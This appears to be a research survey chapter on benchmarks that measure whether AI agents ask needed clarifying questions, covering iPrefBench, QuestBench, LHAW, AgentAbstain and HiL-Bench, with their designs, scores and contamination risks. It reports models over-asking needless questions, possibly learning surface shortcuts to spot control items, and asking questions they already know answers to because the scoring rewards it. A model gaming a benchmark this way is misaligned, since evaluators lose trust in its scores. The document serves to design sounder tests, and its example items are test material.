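Another kind of control leaves a detail out of the request but puts it where the model can find it. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks for agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The phone belongs to a fictional user with 3,051 recorded events across 26 apps, and the agent receives the whole record. Each missing detail is either inferable from this record or "ask-only", meaning only the simulated user knows it. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of guests.

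Of the 130 tasks, 76 have at least one ask-only detail, so the other 54 need no question. Recall and precision work as in HiL-Bench, with ask-only details in place of blockers, except that a repeated request lowers precision here.

The percentages are consistent with a total of 113 ask-only details. The last column gives the number of needless requests, based on that total. In the rows marked "told to clarify", the agent has to look for gaps and ask about them before starting the task.

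| Agent | Tasks completed | Recall | Precision | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 130 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to clarify | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 50 |

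With the extra step, Sonnet 5 obtained 67 more needed details but also made 111 more needless requests. That may be worthwhile, because booking the wrong day is worse than asking an unnecessary question. But a benchmark without inferable details would have shown only the increase in needed details.

It was impossible to tell from a question's wording whether it was needed. Sonnet 5's messages got full marks for being specific, answerable and clear about the options, although two in five of its requests were needless. Agents asked less when they were given more history, which raised precision, but they also failed to ask for details that the history didn't contain. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more of the history.

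The main results combine requests from all 130 tasks, so they don't show how often an agent asked a question in the 54 tasks that needed none. That rate would be the direct counterpart of model X's 80%, but it would be imprecise. With only 54 tasks, a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Control items are also difficult for the simulated user. Ning and colleagues checked 89 exchanges and found two replies not properly supported by the user's profile or the task notes. Both came from tasks with no ask-only detail, where the simulated user had no prepared answer to a needless question and had to improvise. Designers could avoid this by writing a harmless reply for each control, such as "same as usual".

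A user's history is a less reliable guide to their values than to their taste in restaurants. In one task, the user wants to record a "usual morning workout". Older records show runs, but for the past month the user has gone cycling instead. The benchmark treats the answer as inferable, so it would count "Run or ride?" as a needless question. That is fair for a workout, because a wrong entry takes a second to correct. But an older person who has always turned down help may feel differently after a fall, so asking would be worthwhile even with years of refusals on record.

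### Gaps that make no difference

In some control items, a detail is missing from both the request and the history, but no answer would change what the model should do. The airline in the flight example from Huang and colleagues is such a detail. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from long tasks, separates these harmless gaps from critical ones. These controls are the best test of whether a model considers how an answer would affect the decision or just asks about any missing detail.

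Suppose the older person in the care example says that keeping an independent routine matters most. Then carers at home are better than a residential home whether or not she minds paid strangers, so no question is worth asking.

A paired version of this request can add the niece's offer to move in, this time worth 10 if the person minds strangers and 4 if she doesn't. Carers at home are worth 8 if she minds strangers and 10 if she doesn't, or 9 on average. An assistant that asks whether she minds strangers can always choose a plan worth 10, so the question is now worth 1, twice the burden of answering it.

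The two versions use the same words from the person and differ only in the available plans. A model that asks about strangers in both has probably learned to raise the subject whenever care comes up.

Designers can use the same arithmetic to check their controls. A request needs no question about preferences if one option is best for every profile that fits it. This check is only as reliable as the list of profiles, and it doesn't cover requests for permission. A control should therefore either grant any necessary permission in advance or end before the step that requires it.

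### Simple policies to score beside the models

A score means little until readers know what a policy with no judgment would score. Every benchmark should publish results for three such policies, using the same model to act on the information each one collects.

One policy never asks. The model gets the request and has to act on it immediately, so its score shows how much guessing earns.

Another baseline asks the same question once on every item, such as "Is there anything else I should know before I start?" If it does well on the ambiguous items, the simulated user probably reveals too much. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) ran a related test, comparing a strategy of asking for clarification with no special strategy. On AmbigQA, asking for clarification cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but it also raised irrelevant questions from 0.02 to 0.91, more than doubled the length of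 conversations, and lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 59.8%. A habit of asking therefore doesn't always raise scores, and publishing this baseline would show on which benchmarks it does.

The most informative policy is a fixed questionnaire, which should be written by someone who knows the subject and the benchmark's rules but hasn't seen any items. A questionnaire about care might cover daily routine, safety at night, money, visitors and family. Every simulated user gets the same questions in the same order. There should be about as many questions as the tested models ask on average, because a long list could win just by covering everything.

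If the questionnaire scores 70% on the ambiguous items and a model scores 74%, only the four-point difference is evidence that the model chose questions to suit the person. A high questionnaire score shows that a model can do well on those items without adapting its questions, but not that any particular model works this way or that the questions are bad. VISTA's opening question, for instance, was useful even though it was the same for everybody.

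A low score from a list of stock questions proves less than a high one, because another author might have written a better list. Several people should write lists independently, and the benchmark's maintainers should publish the best score. That score is still only a lower limit on what stock questions can achieve, since a model trained on the public items could find a list that suits them better than any list written without seeing them.

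Zhao and colleagues' AskBench results give a rough idea of how much simple methods can achieve. They tested a general prompt that has a model list extra questions before it answers. It reached 49.1% accuracy on the incomplete exam questions, compared with 33.2% for the untrained model and 61.5% for the trained one. The prompt still lets the model adapt its questions to the request, so a fixed list would probably do worse.

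### Whether models can learn to spot the controls

Models can learn to recognize control items. For example, if the clear requests in a benchmark are longer than the ambiguous ones, a model can get a perfect difference score by asking whenever a request is short, without considering what the user needs.

The usual approach is to make the two versions of a request differ by only one detail. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use software tools. In each pair, one version is ready to carry out, while the other has a single change to the instruction, data or tools that makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly.

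Under this rule, an agent that always acts scores 0, and so does one that always refuses or asks. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Models X and Y would score about 18% and 57% if their mistakes on the two versions were independent. The best of the 17 models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

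Paired scoring also gives any fixed questionnaire a 0, because it asks questions on the complete version too. That score is right for judging when to ask, but it hides how well the questionnaire does on the ambiguous version, which benchmarks need to report separately.

Even when an ambiguous task and its clear twin differ in only one detail, that detail can reveal which is which. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) made ambiguous versions of data-analysis tasks for *Ambig-DS*. In one group, they renamed the column to be predicted "val_1" or "val_2", gave a decoy column the other name, and removed the words that identified the right one. The clear twins kept their original column names. An agent trained on these pairs could learn to ask whenever it sees "val_1" and "val_2", which would be useless anywhere else. Keeping both renamed columns in the clear version, with a sentence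 that identifies the right one, would remove this clue.

The five models in that study showed no sign of having found such a shortcut. When the prompt encouraged questions, they asked too often on clear tasks, and when it discouraged questions, they guessed on ambiguous ones without asking. Stoisser and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that did well on both kinds of task. But they did not train any models on the pairs, and a shortcut would be most likely to appear during training.

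Even with accidental clues removed, a model could still use a rule such as "if the request doesn't give a budget, ask for one". That rule would work on every pair in which the complete version states the budget and the ambiguous version doesn't. Rules of this kind fail on the pair with the niece because both versions omit the same information, and the model has to compare the plans to see whether it matters.

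## Procedurally generated ambiguity

A rule such as "if the request doesn't give a budget, ask for one" works because a benchmark leaves out the same details in every test. Designers can prevent this by having a program write new items for each test, with new hidden facts and a different missing detail that decides the outcome. A model then can't memorize the answers, and a fixed list of questions helps only if the program keeps leaving out the same kinds of detail.

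Some generators build each problem from a formal model, so a computer can work out which question is needed. Others start with a complete task and remove part of it. Researchers have tried both mainly on logic, mathematics, coding and office work.

### Problems with a computable question

Li, Kim and Wang took the formal route. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, start from a constraint satisfaction problem, which has a set of variables, rules that connect them (C), some values that are already known (A) and a target variable y. The problem is underspecified if C and A leave more than one possible value for y. It is "1-sufficient" if, in addition, there is a single variable x whose value would always settle the target:

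C ∧ A ∧ Known(x) ⇒ Known(y)

In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to find how many are left. The only rule is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the number she started with and x₁, the number she ate, is 1. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or ask nothing. Asking for x₀ is the only correct choice, because the problem already gives x₁ and the answer depends on x₀.

QuestBench contains four sets of such problems. For the logic set, a program searches backwards from a claim about an imaginary person called Alice. It collects groups of facts that would prove the claim and groups that would disprove it, looks for one of each that differ in a single fact, and withholds that fact. For the planning set, it hides facts about how some blocks are stacked at the start. Some planning problems need no question because the shortest plan is the same whatever the hidden facts are, so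 they serve as control items. For the two mathematics sets, human annotators translated school word problems into equations, and the researchers then withheld one number that the answer depends on.

| Set | What the model has to settle | Problems | Best model | Search, 5 steps | Search, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | Whether a claim about Alice is true | 1,150 | 49.9% | 80.6% | 99.8% |
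| Planning-Q | The shortest way to restack some blocks | 7,500 | 47.3% | 27.2% | 93.9% |
| GSM-Q | A school mathematics problem in words | 23,642 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GSME-Q | A school mathematics problem in equations | 6,590 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

The model scores come from experiments that ended in March 2025 and used models that are now old. The mathematics scores cover only two sets, of 288 and 151 problems. Both sets were already easy at the time, partly because their problems have an average of only 3.5 variables to ask about.

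The last two columns show results for a simple search program that applies the rules for a limited number of steps. With ten steps, it finds a right question for nearly every logic problem without any judgment about people or language. A model that learned this search would ask a different, correct question each time, so generating the problems does prevent a model from relying on a memorized list here. But the model would have learned to search written rules, which requests involving someone's values rarely include. Li and colleagues deliberately left out preference tasks because they saw no universally right question in them.

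Better reasoning alone doesn't seem to make a model good at choosing which question to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30.1% at choosing the question across all the logic problems, and only 30.8% on those it could solve once it had the missing fact.

The latest results come from MT-InfoSeek, by Huang and colleagues, which extends QuestBench to problems with up to four missing variables. Recent models solved the extended mathematics set so reliably that the team wrote a new generator with longer chains of equations. Logic problems remained hard, and no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time when two variables were missing. With three missing, none passed 20%. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

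MT-InfoSeek also has features that make stock questions less effective. In the mathematics problems, the variables a model may ask about include decoys, such as values it could already derive and plausible quantities that don't affect the answer. The number of questions needed can also vary with the hidden answer. In one example, the model knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin takes three questions. A model that always asked the same three would ask two unnecessary questions when the animal was a shark.

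### Removing details from complete tasks

Office tasks and bug reports have no formal rules, so no program can prove which question should be asked. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI instead remove details from complete tasks, then run AI agents to see what difference this makes.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits the instructions into removable details about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It gives each detail a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning how badly a wrong value would damage the task, and another for guessability, meaning how easily an agent could recover the right value. The details are then ranked by

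priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file would score 1 and 0, for a priority of 1. An equally critical input file that an agent might find by listing the folder would have a priority of 0.5. Gemini then deletes one or two high-priority details, and agents attempt the altered task several times. The researchers label the task based on the agents' results.

| Label | What happened in the trials | Variants released |
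|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the results varied | 94 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded in the same way | 70 |
| New task | Every run reached the same result, which was wrong for the original task but right for the altered one | 0 |

The "new task" label covers deletions that leave a complete request for something else. Without its age range, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users, which needs no clarification. The pipeline made 233 candidates from 13 office tasks, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

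This check comes closer to measuring value of information than a list of gaps does, because its label depends on whether the missing detail changes the result. The benign variants can also serve as control items.

The labels depend on which agent ran the trials. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 never succeeded on coding tasks labeled outcome-critical, but Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 26% of them in at least one of three runs, Gemini 3 Flash on 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45%. GPT-5.2 also succeeded on every coding task with the other two labels, which is what the definitions would produce if its own runs had set them. A question that GPT-5.2 needs to ask could therefore be unnecessary for Sonnet. Luck also affects the labels, because an agent that would guess the missing detail 30% of the time still fails three runs in a row 34% of the time.

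The best-known finding from this work is about needless questions on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that involve software tools. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 had over-asked in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 8% and 15% for the other three models. The judge may have been too strict, since it also faulted the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of those runs, and the most common fault across the models was putting several points in one question.

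Two other results support the finding without relying on that judge. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both completed 32 percentage points more of the MCP-Atlas tasks when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions and Sonnet only 186. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% on benign ones, so its asking depended only weakly on whether the answer mattered. (The paper gives its overall rate on these tasks as 73% in one place and 87% in another, so that gap is approximate.)

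Pu and colleagues also varied the prompt's description of the user. Sonnet asked 266 questions when the user was sitting alongside to help and 124 when the user was a busy executive. The number of questions fell by 53%, but the gain in partial progress from asking fell by only 35%, so Sonnet seems to have dropped its less useful questions first.

### A generator for questions about values

None of these projects generates items about a person's values. A generator for them could borrow from QuestBench by assuming a simple formal model of what someone cares about and hiding part of it:

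1. Draw a user by giving each of several concerns a weight of 1 (minor) or 3 (major), with equal probability.
2. State some of the weights in the request and leave the others out.
3. Draw the options and score each from 0 to 5 on every concern. The utility of an option is the sum of its scores multiplied by the user's weights.
4. Calculate the value of information of asking about each concern.
5. Find the question with the highest average value over a large batch of items, and keep an item only if a different question is best for it.

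In an item based on the care example, the request says that the older person cares a great deal about running her own day, so independence has a weight of 3. The request doesn't mention safety, company or money, so each has an expected weight of 2. The scores are invented.

| Concern | Expected weight | Carers at home | Residential home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 2 | 3 | 4 |
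| Company | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Money | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected utility | | 27 | 25 |

Without the question, carers at home are the better choice, with an expected utility of (26 + 28) / 2 = 27. If company is a minor concern, carers at home have a utility of 26 and the residential home 20. If it is a major concern, the utilities are 28 and 30, so the residential home is better. The expected utility after asking is (26 + 30) / 2 = 28, so the question is worth 1.

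A question about safety is worth 0 because the plan with carers at home scores higher whatever the answer, by 24 to 21 or 30 to 29. A question about money is also worth 0 because the two plans score the same on money.

If safety is the best question over the whole batch, as it might well be for decisions about care, the generator keeps this item. With a burden of 0.5 per question, four strategies would score as follows, averaged over all the weights the user might have:

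| Strategy | Average utility of the chosen plan | Burden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Ask about safety | 27 | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| Ask about company | 28 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| Ask about all four concerns | 28 | 2 | 26 |

The stock question about safety does worse here than silence, and the full questionnaire does worst of all.

The fifth step can backfire because discarding items changes how often each question is best among those left. If safety is the best question on 40% of items and the others are best on 30%, 20% and 10%, discarding the safety items leaves one question that is best on half of the remaining set. A stock question would then work more often than before, and a model would also learn never to ask about safety. Keeping equal numbers of items for each question would be better, since any fixed choice would then be best only a quarter of the time. Designers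 should also keep only items where no question other than the best one is worth its burden. Otherwise a stock question could be almost as good as the best one on every item and get nearly full credit.

### What a model can still learn from a generator

Deleting words from an instruction often leaves an obvious gap. One office task in *LHAW* told the agent to make sure all cell values in a spreadsheet were horizontally centered in their cells. After the deletion, the instruction was to make sure they "are in their cells". Nobody would write that, so a model can detect the omission without considering what the user needs. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file". They suggest that agents tend to make confident wrong guesses about these, whereas a deletion may alert them to the missing information.

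Vague phrases can also become a clue if one program writes them all. For *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote programming tasks in three set ways, by removing the goal, removing a premise or replacing a precise term with a vague one. People then checked the results, but someone who reads tasks one at a time may not notice that many of them share the same phrasing. A quick check is to train a small text classifier to predict, from the wording alone, what kind of detail is missing. If the classifier does much better than chance on new items, a model could probably learn the same clue.

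If each request from the care generator left out only one concern, a model could identify the right question by noticing what was missing. Leaving out three concerns, only one of which matters, prevents this.

Even without such clues, a model trained on a single generator may learn a single habit. In the care generator, when there are two options and the unknown weights are all equally uncertain, the best question is always about the unmentioned concern on which the options differ most. A model could learn to find that concern and ask about it. This sensible rule would fail with someone who refuses to sell the house at any price, or who doesn't yet know how much company matters to them.

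There is little evidence on how far such habits carry over to new settings. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a model trained to clarify ambiguous questions about tables. On two sets of general-knowledge questions outside its training data, the model asked for clarification 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, so it hadn't learned to ask everywhere. But this test checked for over-asking and doesn't show whether the model would ask when it should.

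The remedy is to reserve whole generators for the test, because developers may train on the output of a familiar one, and new items from it would not be enough. De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) offer their method for generating scenarios as a source of training data, and Scale AI, in its summary of *LHAW*, suggests using that pipeline the same way. For values, developers could practice on the care generator and face a different one in the test, with five options instead of two, firm limits instead of weights, and some users who are unsure. If the practice and test items were about equally hard, a sharp drop in the score would suggest that the model had learned how the practice items were made. Ideally, someone else would write the test generator, since the same designers might build the same assumptions into both.

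Generated values may also be unlike real ones. The care generator draws each weight independently, but VISTA's results suggest that one of a person's answers can reveal a lot about the rest. A model trained on independent weights would learn to ignore these connections. Designers could avoid this problem by taking whole profiles from survey respondents. Common questions can also be useful, as VISTA's opening question was, so items built to defeat them don't fairly represent real conversations, and a high score on those items doesn't show how well a model would do with typical people.

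### Tying a surface feature to a value, then breaking the tie

Designers can also plant a misleading clue and measure how much a model relies on it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to test what models infer from a person's past choices. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that the patient values explanations, or just that the patient likes family doctors.

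In the benchmark, a prompt lists 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI assistants. The preferred assistant always has the same value and the same surface feature. For example, it might avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected one promotes justice and uses informal language. The last choice swaps the surface features, so the model has to predict whether the user would pick the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice. The main measure is the share of predictions that follow the value.

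Across nine models, that share averaged 0.30, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Longer lists of choices made almost no difference. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The items seem clear, since people who knew which combinations to look for matched them to the right options 98% of the time.

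The result shows that when a value and a surface feature explained the listed choices equally well, these models, which date from early 2025 or before, tended to go by the surface feature. Either prediction is defensible in that case, so the result doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time.

Models in this test could not ask the user anything, although one question would have resolved the ambiguity: "Would you still choose this assistant if it wrote informally?" A version that allows questions could use the same design. In the development items, every user who writes formally would put independence first, and every user who writes casually would put company first. In the test items, writing style would be unrelated to values. A model that had learned to infer values from style would skip the question it needed to ask and often arrange the wrong care. Training another copy of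 the model on items without this correlation would show how many of the mistakes came from the shortcut. However, this method can expose only the shortcuts that designers think to plant.

### Generated and hand-made gaps

HiL-Bench, which is made by hand, and LHAW, which is generated, can be compared because both use software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. HiL-Bench kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking questions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of LHAW's outcome-critical coding tasks without asking, though this counts the best of three runs. LHAW also deletes information only from the opening instructions, not from what an agent discovers as it works. On this evidence, HiL-Bench's hand-made gaps are better at separating necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

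Hand-annotated benchmarks are slow to replace. For *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), annotators put one to three ambiguities into each of 419 programming tasks, wrote a key question and an answer for each ambiguity, and checked each other's work. Once developers have trained on such a set, its owners have to do all of this again. A generator can produce a new set in a few hours or days, although a model that has memorized the source task may be able to supply the missing detail without asking.

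For coding, it makes sense to rank models on hand-made gaps and use generated ones to check whether a high score holds up on new items. Values are harder, because hand-written profiles and generated weights are both assumptions about people. Generated items can still expose stock questions, since the designers know exactly how useful each question is within their own model. But testing whether a question reveals anything about a real person requires data on choices that real people have made.

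## Private held-out splits and contamination checks

Some designers keep part of a benchmark private so that they can test models on material developers could not have trained on. HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, has 200 public tasks and 100 private ones, with each set split evenly between software and databases. Almost all the evidence on how well private items work comes from coding, and none of it concerns questions about values.

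### What a private split protects

Keeping items private protects their wording and hidden answers. A model may have learned from a public task that a "quick" pit stop takes under 25 seconds (an invented figure), but that won't help it with a private task about school districts.

A private split does not hide the features it shares with the public one. In HiL-Bench, these include the answering tool, the kinds of gap and the usual number of blockers. A routine fitted to these features, such as asking for exact definitions until about four replies have been useful, would score equally well on both splits. Matching scores are therefore evidence against memorized answers, but not against formulaic questions.

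Designers can make habits learned on the public items less transferable by drawing the private items from a different source. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) divides 1,865 software problems by project, with 11 public projects, 12 held-out ones and 18 that belong to startups. However, private items chosen this way may be harder. In September 2025, Scale AI reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public problems and 14.9% of the startups' problems, but nobody can tell from those figures how much of the drop came from contamination. Ideally, a benchmark would have one private set made exactly like the public one, to detect memorized answers, and another made by different people or a held-out generator, to detect habits.

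Publishing some questions without their answers can help to separate memorized answers from familiarity with the questions. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents BLUR, a benchmark of 573 questions from people who half remember a book, a film or a place. Models search the web for the item and do not question the person. The researchers published 100 questions with answers and 250 without, kept the other 223 private, and set up a leaderboard for each group. A model that does much better on the questions with public answers has probably memorized some of those answers.

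A question-asking benchmark could publish some requests without their hidden values. Developers would see what the requests look like but could not run the simulated user, which needs those values to reply. This safeguard fails if the designers made a request by deleting a detail from a public task, because developers can find the missing detail in the original.

### How large a gap has to be

With 100 private tasks, only a large difference between public and private scores stands out from chance. If a model's true pass rate is 60% on both groups, the standard error of the difference is

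√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points. By the usual standard of about two standard errors, a gap has to reach 12 points before it counts as evidence of anything. Even if memorization did raise the public score by 12 points, the test would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have to be 17 points. Within software or databases alone, where the comparison is between 100 public and 50 private tasks, the threshold rises from 12 to 17 points.

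Writing more private tasks would help only to a limited extent, because the 200 public tasks are also a small sample. Even with an unlimited private set, the threshold would stay near 7 points.

Testing older models on the same tasks can help distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty. The four models that Trinh and colleagues tested for the paper predate the public tasks and could not have trained on them, so any gap between their public and private scores comes from luck or a difference in difficulty. If those models also score 8 points higher on the public tasks, an 8-point gap for a new model is no cause for suspicion. If they do equally well on both sets, the new model's gap deserves a closer look, although chance could still explain it.

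### HiL-Bench's scores from April to December 2026

The leaderboard's scores rose sharply in eight months, but the page doesn't make clear what they measure. Trinh and colleagues' text on the page still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24% of tasks solved and an Ask-F1 of 44%. The list below it puts Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67% and Opus 4.6 30th with 38.33%, a score that matches neither figure in the text.

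The table compares the list with the April results in the revised version of Trinh and colleagues' paper. The April columns average the results for databases and software.

| Model | Solved, April | Ask-F1, April | Listed score, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.7% | 28% | 4.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 34% | 9.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.3% | 43% | 35.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 44% | 38.33% |

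The two GPT scores are within two tasks of the April success rates and far from the Ask-F1 scores, so the listed metric is probably still the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

The scores also seem to combine public and private tasks. Muse Wonder's 79.67% is 239 tasks out of 300, and Opus 4.6's 38.33% is 115 out of 300. Their error margins also fit a sample of 300. Three entries, including the coding agent Devin's SWE-2, have scores and margins that fit 200 tasks, the size of the public set. Those three may not have been tested on the private tasks.

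Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 14 and 15 points under the same names, so something about the test has probably changed. The limit on the number of steps an agent may take could have increased. Scale Labs raised this limit from 250 to 500 for newer models in July 2026 on *SWE Atlas*, a related benchmark. When Trinh and colleagues classified tool-use failures on database tasks without the question tool, 82.5% of Claude's and 56% of Gemini's came from never making the decisive call, most commonly because the agent had used up its steps exploring. For the two GPT models, the figures were 5% and 7%. Extra steps would therefore help Claude and Gemini and do little for GPT, which would fit the pattern in the table. This is a guess, and changes to the tasks or the judge could also be responsible.

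Whatever the cause, the rise from 24% to 80% overstates the progress. Opus 4.6's current score of 38% is a better starting point, and the rise from there is 41 points. With margins of error of four to six points, that gain is too large to be due to chance.

The combined score does not show how much of the gain carries over to private tasks. At the extreme, a model could solve all 200 public tasks from memory and need only 39 of the 100 private ones to reach 239. That 39% is almost exactly Opus 4.6's overall rate, so the entire gain could have come from the public tasks. Nothing in the scores suggests that this happened, and a model that improved equally on both groups would have the same total. Scale could settle the question by publishing separate public and private scores for each model.

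The list also has no Ask-F1 scores, so the newer models may solve more tasks by asking better questions or just by asking more of them. Scale Labs concludes in its summary of *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up study from May 2026, that coding agents had learned how to ask well but not when to ask.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. HiL-Bench's private tasks are such a subset. A stricter option is to rank models on private items alone. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark of freelance projects, all the scores come from 230 private projects, and the ten public ones only illustrate the format. This approach would widen HiL-Bench's margin of error at a 60% pass rate from about 5.5 points to 9.6. The loss of precision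 would be worth it, because even a precise score is hard to interpret when developers may have trained on the tasks.

### Repeated submissions

A developer can also fit a model to private tasks without seeing them, by submitting many versions and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a 60% chance of solving any private task. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on 100 tasks. Reporting only that version raises the score by about 9 points with no change in ability.

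Developers can also use scores to learn which stock questions work. A developer could submit one version that always asks about units, another that asks about date ranges and a third that asks about rounding, then combine the habits that raised the score. This would tailor a fixed set of questions to the private split without exposing its answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The developer therefore can't use small differences to tell which change helped. The method suits competitions with thousands of test items better than it suits HiL-Bench. Its guaranteed accuracy improves only with the cube root of the number of items, and for 20 submissions on 100 tasks the error bound is around 40 points, which guarantees almost nothing. In practice,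 the method would still block much of the trial and error, but it would also hide real improvements smaller than the margin.

*The reusable holdout* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes another approach, which compares the result on the developer's own data with the result on the private data. If the two are close, the procedure returns the developer's own number, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the private data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the private result with random noise added. On HiL-Bench, a developer would submit a model with its public score and learn only whether the private score was within about 12 points of the public one.

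Both methods depend on the developer seeing only a score, which may not be the case when the benchmark runs on the developer's own servers.

### Who holds the private tasks

When Scale tests a model through its developer's service, the private tasks pass through the developer's computers. On most benchmarks, this exposes only the problems, but a question-asking benchmark also exposes hidden answers, because the tool sends them whenever the model asks a good question. HiL-Bench tasks are almost impossible to solve without every blocker's answer, so a model that solves 80% of them will have received nearly all the answers for the tasks it solved. A developer who kept the logs could train the next model on them. Agreements not to store test traffic reduce this risk, and Scale can avoid it for open-weight models by running them on its own machines.

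Scale AI also does business with the companies it ranks, and describes itself as one of the world's leading suppliers of training data for foundation models. It could keep every private task secret and still sell practice tasks written to similar rules, perhaps by the same annotators. Models trained on those tasks would learn the typical kinds of gap, which a private split does not protect. Trinh and colleagues present Ask-F1 as a training target as well as a measure, so developers have good reason to want such data.

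Meta's position is the most awkward because it bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025 and makes the Muse models, one of which leads the leaderboard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, among the senior authors who did the work while at Scale. None of this is evidence that Meta has seen the private tasks, but outsiders have to take Scale's word that it hasn't. Having an independent party hold the tasks would remove the doubt.

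A public body could take on that role. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how Scale built DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with a US government center for AI standards. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy head, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that the data had to be held out for the results to be trustworthy. For the same reason, it would be better for the holder to have no customers on the leaderboard.

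### When a model remembers the original task

Keeping items private does not fully protect many question-asking benchmarks from contamination, because their designers create items by deleting information from public tasks. HiL-Bench does this with tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, and QuestBench does it with school mathematics problems. A model trained on the complete task may have memorized the missing detail, even if the incomplete version is private.

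Such a model can answer without asking, which looks like skillful inference, or it can ask anyway, which HiL-Bench's scoring favors. In training, a question about a new blocker earns its full reward even if the model already knew the answer. In the evaluation, a model that doesn't ask about something it already knows loses recall, which lowers its Ask-F1. Asking a question whose answer the model already knows has zero information gain, so it is formulaic in the strictest sense, but the transcript is identical to that of a model that needed to know.

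The best evidence that models memorize source tasks comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping it. First, many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details missing from the description. Second, models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

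To look for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. In the strongest cases, a separate judge checked that GPT-5, which had the solutions, had not given them away. OpenAI published examples instead of a rate, so the audit does not show how much memorization raised any model's score.

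In one example, the tests for a repair to Django, a web framework, require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description does not explicitly ask for. Most people would have to ask for the exact name, so the omission would work very well as a blocker in HiL-Bench. GPT-5.2 solved the task without needing to ask, recalling in its written reasoning that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

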